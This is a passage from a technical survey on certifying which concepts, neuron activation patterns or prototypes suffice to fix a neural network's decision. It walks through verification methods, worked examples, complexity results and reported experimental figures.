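The algorithm makes one check per unit, and its result is subset-minimal if every superset of a sufficient set is sufficient. To prove this, let $R$ be the set it returns, and suppose some proper subset $T$ of $R$ is sufficient. Choose a unit $i$ in $R$ but not in $T$. The algorithm kept $i$ because $S \setminus \{i\}$ was not sufficient when it checked $i$. The algorithm only removes units from $S$, so $S$ contained all of $R$ at that point, and $S \setminus \{i\}$ contained all of $T$. Since $T$ is sufficient, $S \setminus \{i\}$ was also sufficient, which is a contradiction.

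The condition holds for a box but can fail for a fixed baseline. Suppose a head outputs 1 when an odd number of its three concepts are present, and every free concept takes the value 0. The input (1, 1, 1) gives the output 1. Holding only $c_1$ gives the state (1, 0, 0) and the same output, so $\{c_1\}$ is sufficient. Holding $c_1$ and $c_2$ gives (1, 1, 0) and the output 0, so adding $c_2$ makes the set insufficient. The deletion algorithm starts with all three concepts, finds that removing any one changes the output, and returns all three, although any single concept is sufficient. With 101 concepts, all present, it would return all 101.

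A baseline is safe when it is the worst case. Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from a representation, and they make the erased state the worst case by assuming that the head is monotone, meaning that adding a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class.

### Sufficient reasons on a working concept bottleneck

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) apply the worst-case check to bottlenecks trained on real images. Their concept scores come from CLIP, a model that measures how well a phrase fits a picture. They rescale each score so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the training data. For each class, their head adds up one nonlinear curve per concept, which they extract from an ensemble of decision trees. A typical curve starts flat, rises or falls steeply where the concept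 becomes recognisable, and then flattens.

The check is the same as for a linear head, except that the worst value of a free concept may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a rival class $\ell$, let $\delta_\ell^{(j)}(z)$ be how much concept $j$ favours the predicted class over $\ell$ when its score is $z$, and let $\delta_\ell^{(\emptyset)}$ be the constant part of the difference. Then $S$ is sufficient if, for every rival,

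$$\delta_\ell^{(\emptyset)} + \sum_{j \in S} \delta_\ell^{(j)}(z_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \min_{z \in [0,1]} \delta_\ell^{(j)}(z) > 0.$$

Their program starts with the runner-up class and fixes concepts, beginning with those that would help that class most if left free, until it can no longer win. It then does the same for each remaining rival, fixing more concepts where necessary. The resulting set is sufficient but may contain redundant concepts, so the program removes these one at a time until the set is subset-minimal.

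For a satellite image of a highway, the explanation keeps four of the seven concepts that contribute to the highway score. These four concern slip roads, bridges and junctions, lane markings, and harbour structures such as piers. On average, the explanations keep about half of the concepts in the head. The certificate also covers scores outside the range of the training data, because the output of a tree ensemble is constant beyond the outermost training points. A score of 1.05 therefore has the same effect as a score of 1, whereas the output of a linear head would keep changing with the score.

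The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes an earlier method by Ciravegna and colleagues that derives logical rules from concept bottlenecks, using recorded concept activations and the labels the network predicted. Those rules summarise the recorded cases, whereas the inequality above covers every combination of scores in the box. Like any certificate over a box, the inequality covers only the head.

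### Heads with hidden layers

The x-ray model of Koh and colleagues has a head with hidden layers, where the effect of one concept can depend on the values of the others. The worst value for each concept can no longer be found separately, so the check requires a verifier.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, spell out the encoding that Ignatiev and colleagues used. For each ReLU neuron with weighted sum $a$, one writes

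$$a = x - s, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad s \ge 0,$$

with a yes/no variable $q$ that forces $x = 0$ when $q = 1$ and $s = 0$ when $q = 0$. Then $x$ is the neuron's output, since a positive $a$ has to go entirely into $x$ and a negative one into $s$. One adds the values of the fixed units, the ranges of the free ones and the condition that some rival class scores at least as high as the predicted one. If a solver proves that these constraints have no solution, the set is sufficient. In the worst case, the solver has to try both values of $q$ for every neuron, which is where the exponential cost comes from.

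Faster verifiers avoid the case distinctions by computing bounds. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Consider a head with two concepts and

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_2), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5.$$

When the concept scores are between 0 and 1, $c_2$ cancels out and the output score is $c_1 - 0.5$. At $c_1 = 1$ the output score is always 0.5, so $\{c_1\}$ is sufficient for a positive answer. Interval arithmetic gives $h_1$ the range from 1 to 2 and $h_2$ the range from 0 to 1. It then combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although no single value of $c_2$ produces both. The resulting lower bound on the output score is −0.5, so interval arithmetic can't prove that $\{c_1\}$ is sufficient.

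Such a method is sound, because whatever it proves is true, but incomplete, because it fails to prove some true claims. When a proof fails, the deletion algorithm has to keep the unit, so in this example it returns both concepts. That set is still guaranteed to be sufficient, but it isn't minimal. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the result as minimal only relative to the verifier. If a smaller region never produces looser bounds, as is true of interval arithmetic, then every superset of a provable set is provable, and the proof above shows that the same verifier couldn't certify any proper subset of the returned set. Tighter bounds give smaller sets; in the example, a method that tracks each neuron as a linear function of the inputs would show that $c_2$ cancels, and the algorithm would return $\{c_1\}$.

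Even with a perfect verifier, finding the smallest sufficient set is hard, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding a nearly smallest one is hard too. For $n$ units and any $\epsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a baseline or probabilistic sufficient reason whose size is within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest. For robust reasons, it is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard to get within a factor of $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$. Returning all $n$ units is within a factor of $n$ of any non-empty reason, so unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm for a fixed baseline can guarantee a much better approximation than returning every unit.

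These are worst-case results about ReLU networks in general, and they concern the smallest set. Finding a subset-minimal set over a box still takes only one verifier call per unit, though each call may be slow. Using concepts instead of pixels means fewer calls, each on a smaller network. The x-ray head has 10 units to try and three layers to verify, compared with tens of thousands of pixels and a full image network.

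### Faster checks, so far only over inputs

Recent speedups are for explanations in pixels. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike. This produces a smaller network that outputs intervals containing the original network's outputs. If the interval for the predicted class lies above all the others, the candidate set is sufficient for the original network too. If the intervals overlap, the program takes a counterexample from the small network and runs it through the original. If the original also changes its answer, the feature being tested has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the counterexample came from the merging, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

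They illustrate this, in slightly simplified form, on a network with three hidden neurons and the input (0, 1, 1). With features 2 and 3 fixed, merging all three hidden neurons gives an output between 31 and 59 for the predicted class and between 12 and 28 for the other class. These intervals don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, the intervals widen to 17–59 and 4–28, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the intervals to 37–55 and 8–22, which proves that feature 3 is sufficient on its own.

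The method ends with the same subset-minimal set as plain deletion on the full network, but takes less time. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for MNIST digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10 photographs, and from about six and a half hours to under three for traffic signs (the GTSRB collection). In the same paper, Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that test sufficiency on samples instead of proving it, returned sets that were actually sufficient for at most 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs.

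Queiroz and colleagues shorten each query in another way. They split a feature's range in half, simplify the network for each half, and check the halves one by one. This reduced the time by about 40% for some datasets on deeper networks, but the overhead often outweighed the gain on small networks.

Boumazouza and colleagues try to free many features at once. It is not enough to check them individually, as the bird example shows. Wing can go alone and beak can go alone, but freeing both brings the score to 0. Their method, FAME, adds up the worst-case costs as for a linear head. It first computes, for each rival class $i$ and the predicted class $c$, a linear upper bound on how far the rival could get ahead,

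$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \le W^i x' + w^i,$$

which holds over the whole region of allowed inputs. From this bound, it reads off how much each feature could help each rival. A set of features can go together if the combined help leaves every rival at or below zero. So the exact test for a linear head becomes, for a deep network, a sound but incomplete test on a linear bound.

If all features may vary at once, the bound is often too loose to free any of them. FAME therefore begins with a region in which at most $m$ features may differ from the original image, frees what it can, computes new bounds and repeats. It uses a greedy rule to choose which features to free. In a single round, this rule ran 9 to 12 times as fast as an exact solver and kept, on average, fewer than nine more features than the solver did.

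The table compares FAME with VeriX+, the leading exact program for such explanations, on fully connected (FC) and convolutional (CNN) networks. Sizes are average feature counts. The last column adds a final VeriX+ run that ensures minimality.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FC | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, CNN | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
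| Traffic signs, FC | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, CNN | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME alone often returns a smaller set than VeriX+, although only VeriX+ guarantees minimality. This can happen because subset-minimal reasons for the same decision can differ in size, and the two programs arrive at different ones. The third row needs some caution because Boumazouza and colleagues also list 243 features for that network after a single round, and further rounds should only remove features.

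FAME and the merging method both explain decisions in terms of input features rather than concepts, but neither requires those features to be pixels. A concept head is itself a network, so one could run either method on it, with the concept scores as inputs and the limits of the box as the allowed region.

### What a concept score contains

A certificate over the head is a statement about concept scores, which may contain more information than the concepts' names suggest. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. Task leakage means that a predicted score contains more information about the class than the true concept label does, or $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, where $I$ measures shared information. Inter-concept leakage means that the score for one concept contains information about another beyond what the true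 labels share. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates task leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which raises its score for the class "male".

Koh and colleagues had used accuracy on the concepts to estimate how well a model's concepts match the real ones. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed why this is not enough. They trained a bottleneck to tell odd digits from even ones with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all fours and fives from the data. The true answer to both concepts was then always "no", so a head that used the true labels could do no better than guess. A head that used the predicted scores was right 69% of the time. They had trained the encoder before the head, so its training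 did not reward storing anything about odd and even. The scores still carried that information because they are probabilities. The predicted probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and that distance helps identify which other digit it is.

In a second experiment, the class depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck represented only two. A classifier given the true labels of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two scores also encoded the third concept. Neither adding an unlabelled unit to absorb the missing concept nor training the units to be uncorrelated fixed the problem.

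Leakage doesn't invalidate any certificate, but it can make a certificate misleading to read. In the digit experiment, the two scores together are trivially sufficient for the answer "odd". In words, the explanation is that the digit is neither a 4 nor a 5. But this is also true of every even digit in the data, so the same words would equally explain the answer "even".

Intervals, which keep a single neuron from being trivially sufficient, also help here. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues survey interval explanations for inputs in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. In the bird example, {wing, beak} suffices as long as both concept scores are above 5/7, since the lowest possible output score is then above $7 \cdot 5/7 - 5 = 0$. If "has a wing" means any score of at least 0.5, the guarantee must cover a wider range, and neither the pair nor any set of three is sufficient.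 Only all four concepts together guarantee "bird", with a lowest output score of 1. The two-concept reason depends on the encoder being confident, which the words "wing and beak" don't convey.

One can also build the model so that the head receives only a yes or no for each concept. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), these hard concepts brought accuracy back down to about 0.5 on two artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the class. This is strong evidence that class information had leaked through the fine detail of the scores. Hard concepts do not fully prevent leakage, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, defined by random cuts through the input space, can together capture much about the data when the images vary in only a few ways.

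*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that models tend to leak more when they represent each concept by a whole vector instead of one number. Holding such a concept fixed means holding many numbers fixed, so its sufficiency is easier to achieve and less informative. Some models also pass information to the head through a side channel that bypasses the concepts. In these models, even the full list of concepts may not be sufficient unless the side channel also counts as a unit.

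A head with the wrong shape can also bring irrelevant concepts into the sufficient reasons. Bénard and colleagues give an example with two concept scores, where the first alone determines the class score and the second merely depends on the first. Without the small noise they add, the class score is 0 while $g_1$ is below 0.5 and then rises as $10(g_1 - 0.5)$, and the second concept is $g_2 = 1 - 2g_1$ below 0.5 and 0 above. A linear head can't match this curve using $g_1$ alone, but it reproduces the class score exactly as $10g_1 + 5g_2 - 5$, which gives weight to a concept with no effect of its own. Suppose the answer is "yes" when the score is above 1, and take an image with $g_1 = 0.3$ and $g_2 = 0.4$, whose class score is 0. For a head with the true curve, $g_1$ alone guarantees "no". For the linear head, freeing $g_2$ could raise the score to 3, so any sufficient reason over the box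 has to include $g_2$.

To see how often this happens on real images, they added a noisy, truncated copy of every concept to the list and measured what share of each head's selected concepts were copies. With five concepts per class on the thousand-class ImageNet collection, copies made up 72% of the selection for linear heads and 3.8% for their own. On the 200 bird species, the figures were 72% and 24%. Their theorem that irrelevant concepts drop out assumes that every combination of scores can occur. This assumption fails when there are more concepts than dimensions in CLIP's representation, as on ImageNet, so only the experiment supports the result there. They also acknowledge that their models can still leak information about the class that no concept on the list describes.

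## Certifying that a pattern of active and inactive neurons settles the class

A hidden ReLU neuron is on when its value is above zero and off when its value is exactly zero. An activation pattern lists some neurons and the state each must be in. The pattern is sufficient for a class if the network assigns that class to every permitted input that produces those states. Unlike the scores in a concept bottleneck, on/off states have no names. But every ReLU network already has these states, and fixing them makes verification easier.

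### Fixed states make the network linear

A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of the previous layer when it is on and zero when it is off, so its output is a linear function of that layer in either state. If a pattern fixes every neuron up to some layer, that layer is a linear function of the input, and the pattern is equivalent to a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) proves by induction over the layers that the inputs satisfying these inequalities form a convex region. Solvers handle linear conditions quickly, and each fixed state removes one of the on/off choices that make verification slow.

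Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{score} = 1 + h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The network outputs A if the score is above 0 and B otherwise. The input (0.6, 0.2) gives $h_1 = 0.4$, $h_2 = 0$ and a score of 1.4. Its pattern, "$h_1$ on, $h_2$ off", holds wherever $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, which is a quarter of the square of possible inputs. The score there is $1 + x_1 - x_2$, which is always above 0, so the pattern guarantees A.

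We can drop the condition on $h_1$. With $h_2$ off, the score is $1 + h_1$, which is at least 1 whether $h_1$ is on or off. So "$h_2$ off" is sufficient on its own, and it covers half the square. We must keep the condition on $h_2$, because the input (1, 0.8) also has $h_1$ on but scores −0.4.

Fixing the on/off state of every neuron does not always guarantee the decision, whereas fixing every unit at its exact value does. The input (0.8, 0.4) turns both neurons on and gets a score of 1, so the answer is A. But (1, 0.8) also turns both neurons on, and its answer is B. Gopinath and colleagues handle such cases by adding the desired output as a further inequality, here $x_1 + 3x_2 < 3$. The result is correct, but the explanation then includes the decision itself. The threshold $h_2 < 0.5$ works better in this example because it guarantees A for every value of $h_1$ and covers seven eighths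 of the square.

The guarantee ranges over inputs, and so over reachable activations, which can make a pattern shorter than it would be over a box, as in the AND/OR network. The small network that Gopinath and colleagues use as an illustration has two neurons in its second hidden layer,

$$N_{2,1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a - 0.2b), \qquad N_{2,2} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5a + 0.1b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the non-negative outputs of the first layer. It predicts class 1 if $N_{2,1} > N_{2,2}$. They give "$N_{2,1}$ on, $N_{2,2}$ off" as a sufficient pattern. But if $N_{2,1}$ is on, then $0.5a$ exceeds $0.2b$, which forces $N_{2,2}$ off. The second condition is therefore redundant.

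### Patterns from one input and from many

Gopinath and colleagues find patterns in two ways. The first starts with the states of all the network's neurons on a single input. The program frees the last hidden layer, then the one before it, and so on until the guarantee fails. It then restores the layer it just freed and tries to free that layer's neurons one at a time. This is the deletion algorithm with whole layers tried first, so it needs at most one verifier call per layer plus one per neuron in a single layer. Working backwards from the output also keeps the region convex, because every neuron still in the pattern has all its predecessors fixed.

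They ran it on an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons. One pattern for the digit 6 fixes the first layer and one neuron of the second, and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images match it. At the other extreme, a pattern for the digit 9 fixes all 100 neurons, and only one training image matches it.

The second method records which neurons in a single layer are on for each of many inputs, then trains a decision tree to predict the class from those states. Each path through the tree that leads to only one class is a candidate pattern, which the verifier can check in one call. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds to the pattern every neuron that was in the same state for all the recorded inputs following it, then checks the pattern again. If that fails too, the program tries the layer's complete pattern for one input before stopping.

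Their main test was a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and they had 384,221 inputs for it. Learning the patterns took about 45 seconds per layer. The best pattern for the advice "clear of conflict" was at layer 5 and covered about 109,000 inputs. The proof took five minutes, but it succeeded only after the program had strengthened the pattern to constrain 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The shorter rule from the tree was therefore only tested, not proved.

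The certified pattern still saved time as an intermediate step in a longer proof. To show that all inputs in some region $A$ get the advice $B$, one can prove that $A$ implies the pattern and that the pattern implies $B$. For one safety property, this took 7 minutes instead of 31. For another, the direct proof had timed out after 12 hours. No single layer pattern covered that region, so the proof split the region using the patterns of individual inputs up to layer 5, and the longest of the parallel jobs took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

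*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the decision-tree method into an automatic tool and extends it from on/off states to thresholds on a neuron's value. On an MNIST network, a rule with 15 on/off conditions for the digit 2 was right for 95% of the test images that satisfied it, but it applied to only 18% of the relevant images. A threshold rule for the digit 5 was right for every test image that satisfied it and applied to 78% of the relevant images. But this rule uses the network's last layer, which has ten neurons, one per digit. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the others, so it nearly restates the decision.

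The tool first tries to prove a rule within the range of inputs and activations that the supporting data span. If that fails, it fixes every neuron in the layer at its exact value for one input. This second attempt succeeds trivially, just as the set of all units is trivially a sufficient reason, so a proof certifies a region only if the first attempt succeeded.

Failures at the first attempt are unsurprising, because *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-hard if the rule can combine linear inequalities.

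### A pattern for a whole class

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) looks for one pattern per class, using neurons from all layers. A neuron enters the pattern if it is in the same state, active or inactive, for at least a share $\delta$ of the class's training images. Lowering $\delta$ admits more neurons. This makes the pattern stricter, so it is easier to prove that the pattern settles the class, but fewer images match it. For the digit 1, with 1,135 test images, the counts were as follows.

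| $\delta$ | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With $\delta = 0.99$, the verifier Marabou proved that every input following the pattern gets the answer 1. With $\delta = 1$, it could rule out only two of the nine other digits, even among inputs close to one image. Geng and colleagues also found that, for any two digits, some input follows both digits' patterns at $\delta = 1$. The network gives such an input only one answer, so at most one of the ten patterns can be sufficient.

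The usual certificate covers only a small ball around one image. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05 per pixel, and any two images of the same digit in MNIST are further apart than that. Balls of this size around the training images therefore certify none of the test images, while the single pattern for the digit 1 certifies 84% of them.

When a pattern covers too many inputs to prove, one can limit the proof to inputs that both follow the pattern and lie in a ball. Geng and colleagues tried this on seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples (slightly altered images that the network misclassifies). With the $\delta = 0.99$ patterns, they proved six of the seven safe up to a radius of 0.3. The network is still not robust in those balls, because they contain adversarial examples that do not follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network of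 2,568 ReLU neurons, they proved three of seven images safe at a radius of 0.12 and $\delta = 0.9$, but checked only one rival class per image.

### Removing neurons from a class pattern

These patterns are long because they include every neuron that is in the same state for most inputs in the class, even if the guarantee holds without it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove the unnecessary neurons. Their basic method again tries deleting one neuron at a time, with one verifier call for each. A faster variant drops a random group of neurons and keeps the smaller pattern if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. The percentages in the table are the share of the class's test examples that follow the pattern.

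| Class | Starting pattern | One neuron at a time | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour data, label 0 | 102 neurons, 81% | 31 neurons, 95%, 102 calls | 42 neurons, 92%, 47 calls |
| Digit 0 | 751 neurons, 72% | 480 neurons, 99%, 751 calls | 532 neurons, 93%, 33 calls |
| Digit 1 | 745 neurons, 70% | 491 neurons, 99%, 745 calls | 559 neurons, 94%, 27 calls |
| Digit 4 | 712 neurons, 75% | 506 neurons, 97%, 712 calls | 562 neurons, 94%, 25 calls |

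The tumour network has four layers of 32 neurons and the digit network four layers of 256. Shorter patterns cover more inputs, and by a rough estimate the region for digit 4 grew by a factor of $10^9$. But each query becomes harder as the pattern shrinks, because the verifier must work out the state of more neurons.

These figures warrant caution. Geng and colleagues allowed five minutes per query and kept any neuron the verifier could not decide, so the patterns may not be truly minimal. They give no total times, and 751 queries at the limit would take 63 hours. They accept proofs restricted to a ball as well as proofs over all inputs, and don't state which kind the digit results rest on. Their appendix repeats the pattern sizes and call counts for digits 0, 1 and 4 under six other digits, which looks like a copying error. Their theory also doesn't explain why the random method needed only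 33 calls in the experiment. With 480 necessary neurons out of 751, their formula allows about 9,000 calls, far more than plain deletion needs.

A third method uses adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter. If an adversarial example differs from the pattern in just one neuron, that neuron has to stay, because dropping it would make the pattern cover that example. If they differ in several neurons, at least one of those has to stay. This is the hitting-set relation between sufficient reasons and decision-changing sets, applied to the counterexamples an attack finds. The method keeps all the neurons that differ in any of these counterexamples, and the verifier then checks the result. For digit 0, it kept 618 neurons and needed 15 verifier calls.

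No verifier could handle the largest network they tried, VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, so they estimated patterns over the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. The patterns covered about 40% of the training images of each class, on average, and none of the adversarial images they generated with two known attacks followed the pattern of the original class. An attacker who knew the pattern might well be able to generate one that does.

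### A rule for a region and a reason for one decision

A certified pattern settles the class of every input that follows it. For any one of those inputs, the pattern is therefore a sufficient reason for the decision, expressed in on/off states. Fixing a neuron as off holds it at its current value, zero, but fixing it as on lets it take any positive value.

The shortest pattern for a class need not contain the shortest reason for a particular image, because the search for a class pattern considers only neurons that have the same state for nearly all images in the class. One image of a 0 might have a much shorter reason that uses a neuron that is on for only half of all zeros. If an image differs from the class pattern in a single neuron, the pattern provides no reason for that image, even if the network classifies it correctly.

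Gopinath and colleagues also find which values of a single input are enough to guarantee a pattern. They start with an input that follows the pattern and remove values one at a time, as long as the remaining values still guarantee it. In ACAS Xu, they did this with a layer-2 pattern for "clear of conflict" that covered about 51,700 inputs. For one encounter, the distance and two angles guaranteed the pattern, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Those three values also guarantee the advice if the pattern does, but the only pattern that Gopinath and colleagues describe proving sufficient for the advice is the one at layer 5.

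### What the reader learns if the neurons have no meaning

The certified pattern for digit 0 lists 480 neurons and whether each is active or inactive. An engineer can use it to predict the network's answer for any image that matches it, and a program can check new images against it while the network is in use. But a person can't tell from the list what the network detected in the image.

In the 2019 work, Gopinath and colleagues address this by translating the pattern back into inputs. A pattern that fixes all the earlier neurons describes a convex region, so a linear solver can find a large box inside it, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. In ACAS Xu these limits are distances, angles and speeds, and experts on the system confirmed several of the resulting rules as valid and new. Their approval does not certify the boxes, some of which came from patterns that the verifier had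 failed to prove within 12 hours. For digits, the limits apply to pixels. Gopinath and colleagues draw the darkest and lightest images in each box and find that one layer pattern groups the same digit written in different ways, but the reader still has to guess what those images have in common.

Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work, and argue that shorter patterns will be easier to interpret. They do offer some indirect evidence from VGG-19, where they masked the neurons outside an estimated pattern and drew heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the class score. The heatmaps looked almost the same as those for the full network, whereas the pattern of a different class highlighted other regions. The selected neurons therefore account for much of what the heatmap measures, but a heatmap, like a set of pixels, only shows where in the image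 the influence lies.

*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) builds logical rules from activation patterns and interprets their terms in a separate step. It applies this method to a Transformer that classifies text by sentiment. The rules are easier to read than a list of neurons, but they are tested rather than certified because they come entirely from data and only approximate the network.

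## Certifying which prototypes settle a decision

A certified list of active neurons is hard to interpret because the neurons have no labels. A prototype network ties each of its internal units to a piece of a training image that a person can look at. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

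### How a prototype network decides

ProtoPNet's encoder turns an image into a grid of patches, 7 by 7 for bird images. Each patch is a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. The network also stores ten prototypes per class, each a vector of the same length. Training moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of its own class, so it corresponds to a real piece of a photograph.

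For a new image, the network computes the distance $d$ between every patch and every prototype and converts it into a similarity,

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Similarity is high when the distance is small. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity over all patches, which is the prototype's activation. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class. In the example of Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has an activation of 3.954 for the head of that species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

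ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the most activated prototypes. The number shown is set in advance, so nothing ensures that those prototypes settle the decision.

### The abductive latent explanation

Soria and colleagues define a version of this explanation that does come with a guarantee. An abductive latent explanation of the class $c$ of an image $v$ is a set $E$ of facts about the representation of $v$, such that every image sharing those facts gets the same class:

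$$\forall x \in X:\quad \phi_E(\mathrm{enc}(x), \mathrm{enc}(v)) \Rightarrow f(x) = c.$$

Here $\phi_E$ is the condition that the facts in $E$ impose. It can fix the activations of some prototypes, or the distances between some patches and some prototypes. The guarantee covers images, so it covers only activations that some image can produce. Unlike an ordinary sufficient reason, $\phi_E$ may also limit the units it doesn't fix. For example, if an explanation shows the $k$ most activated prototypes, no other prototype can be more active than the weakest one shown.

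Their running example has two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin, and five prototypes. The names only help the reader, since the network has no access to them.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation in a second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| black back | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
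| yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers "royal penguin". The top-1 explanation is that the image shows a royal beak with activation 8. This explanation also fits the second image, which has a royal beak at 8 and no prototype with a higher activation. But the second image scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin.

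The rest of this example's arithmetic uses the paper's numbers but does not appear in the paper. As with any linear head, we give each free prototype the value that most favours the rival class. With only the royal beak fixed, the other activations can be anywhere from 0 to 8. The worst case puts the emperor beak, neck patch and black back at 8 and the yellow crests at 0. Emperor then scores 216 and royal 120, so the top-1 explanation fails. If we also fix the neck patch at 3, the remaining prototypes can't exceed 3. The worst case is now 81 for emperor against 95 for royal, so the top-2 explanation is sufficient.

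This guarantee depends on the limit of 3. If the free prototypes could still reach 8, fixing the royal beak and neck patch would not be enough, because emperor could score 166 against 120. With that higher limit, there are two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, each containing the emperor beak, the royal beak, and either the neck patch or the yellow crests. The emperor beak is in both because raising it alone to 8 gives emperor 117 points against 115. The limit of 3 rules this out in the top-2 explanation, which doesn't include the emperor beak. A reader who sees the two pictures but doesn't know the limit therefore lacks part of the reason.

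Soria and colleagues leave contrastive explanations to future work. In the penguin example with the box from 0 to 8, these explanations are easy to find: the emperor beak alone, the royal beak alone, and the neck patch together with the yellow crests.

### Limits from distances

A top-k explanation ignores how far apart the prototypes are. The second kind of abductive latent explanation uses the fact that a patch very close to one prototype can't also be close to a prototype far from that one. It lists patch-prototype pairs and fixes the distance between the patch and the prototype in each pair.

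Let $z$ be a patch, $p$ a prototype whose distance from $z$ is listed, and $q$ any other prototype. No side of a triangle is longer than the other two together, so

$$d(z,q) \le d(z,p) + d(p,q), \quad d(p,q) \le d(z,p) + d(z,q), \quad d(z,p) \le d(z,q) + d(p,q).$$

The second and third inequalities each give a lower limit on $d(z,q)$. Combining all three gives

$$|d(z,p) - d(p,q)| \;\le\; d(z,q) \;\le\; d(z,p) + d(p,q).$$

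The distance $d(p,q)$ is known because the prototypes don't change after training. When the explanation lists several prototypes for the same patch, one uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

Limits on distance give limits on similarity. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, so its upper limit is the largest of the patches' upper limits, and its lower limit is the largest of their lower limits. The worst-case check on the linear head then works as before.

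The second method treats each listed distance as the radius of a sphere around its prototype, so the patch lies on every sphere. Two of the spheres meet in a smaller sphere, and the smallest ball containing that intersection has its centre $m$ on the line through the two prototypes. If the ball's radius is $r$, the distance from the patch to $q$ lies between $d(m,q) - r$ and $d(m,q) + r$. Each further listed distance gives a new ball with a radius no larger than the previous one.

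A smaller ball doesn't always give better limits. Take two prototypes in the plane at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and a patch at (3, 4), at distance 5 from both. The ball has its centre at (3, 0) and a radius of 4. The table shows the resulting limits on the patch's distance to two other prototypes.

| Other prototype | True distance | Triangle limits | Hypersphere limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 12) | 8 | 7.4 to 17.4 | 8 to 16 |
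| (15, 0) | 12.6 | 10 to 14 | 8 to 16 |

The two listed distances determine the distance to the prototype at (15, 0), but both methods lose this information. If the patch is at $(x, y)$, then $x^2 + y^2 = 25$ and $(x-6)^2 + y^2 = 25$. Subtracting the equations gives $x = 3$, so the squared distance to (15, 0) is $25 - 30 \cdot 3 + 225 = 160$.

The printed formula for the ball's centre also wrongly assumes that the centre is always on the side of the first prototype that faces the second. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two listed distances and $d$ is the distance between the prototypes, the centre should be on the side facing away from the second prototype whenever $r_2^2 > r_1^2 + d^2$. In that case, the ball at the printed position doesn't contain the patch, and a program that followed the formula could certify a false claim. Allowing the offset to be negative corrects the formula.

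### Building the set and cutting it down

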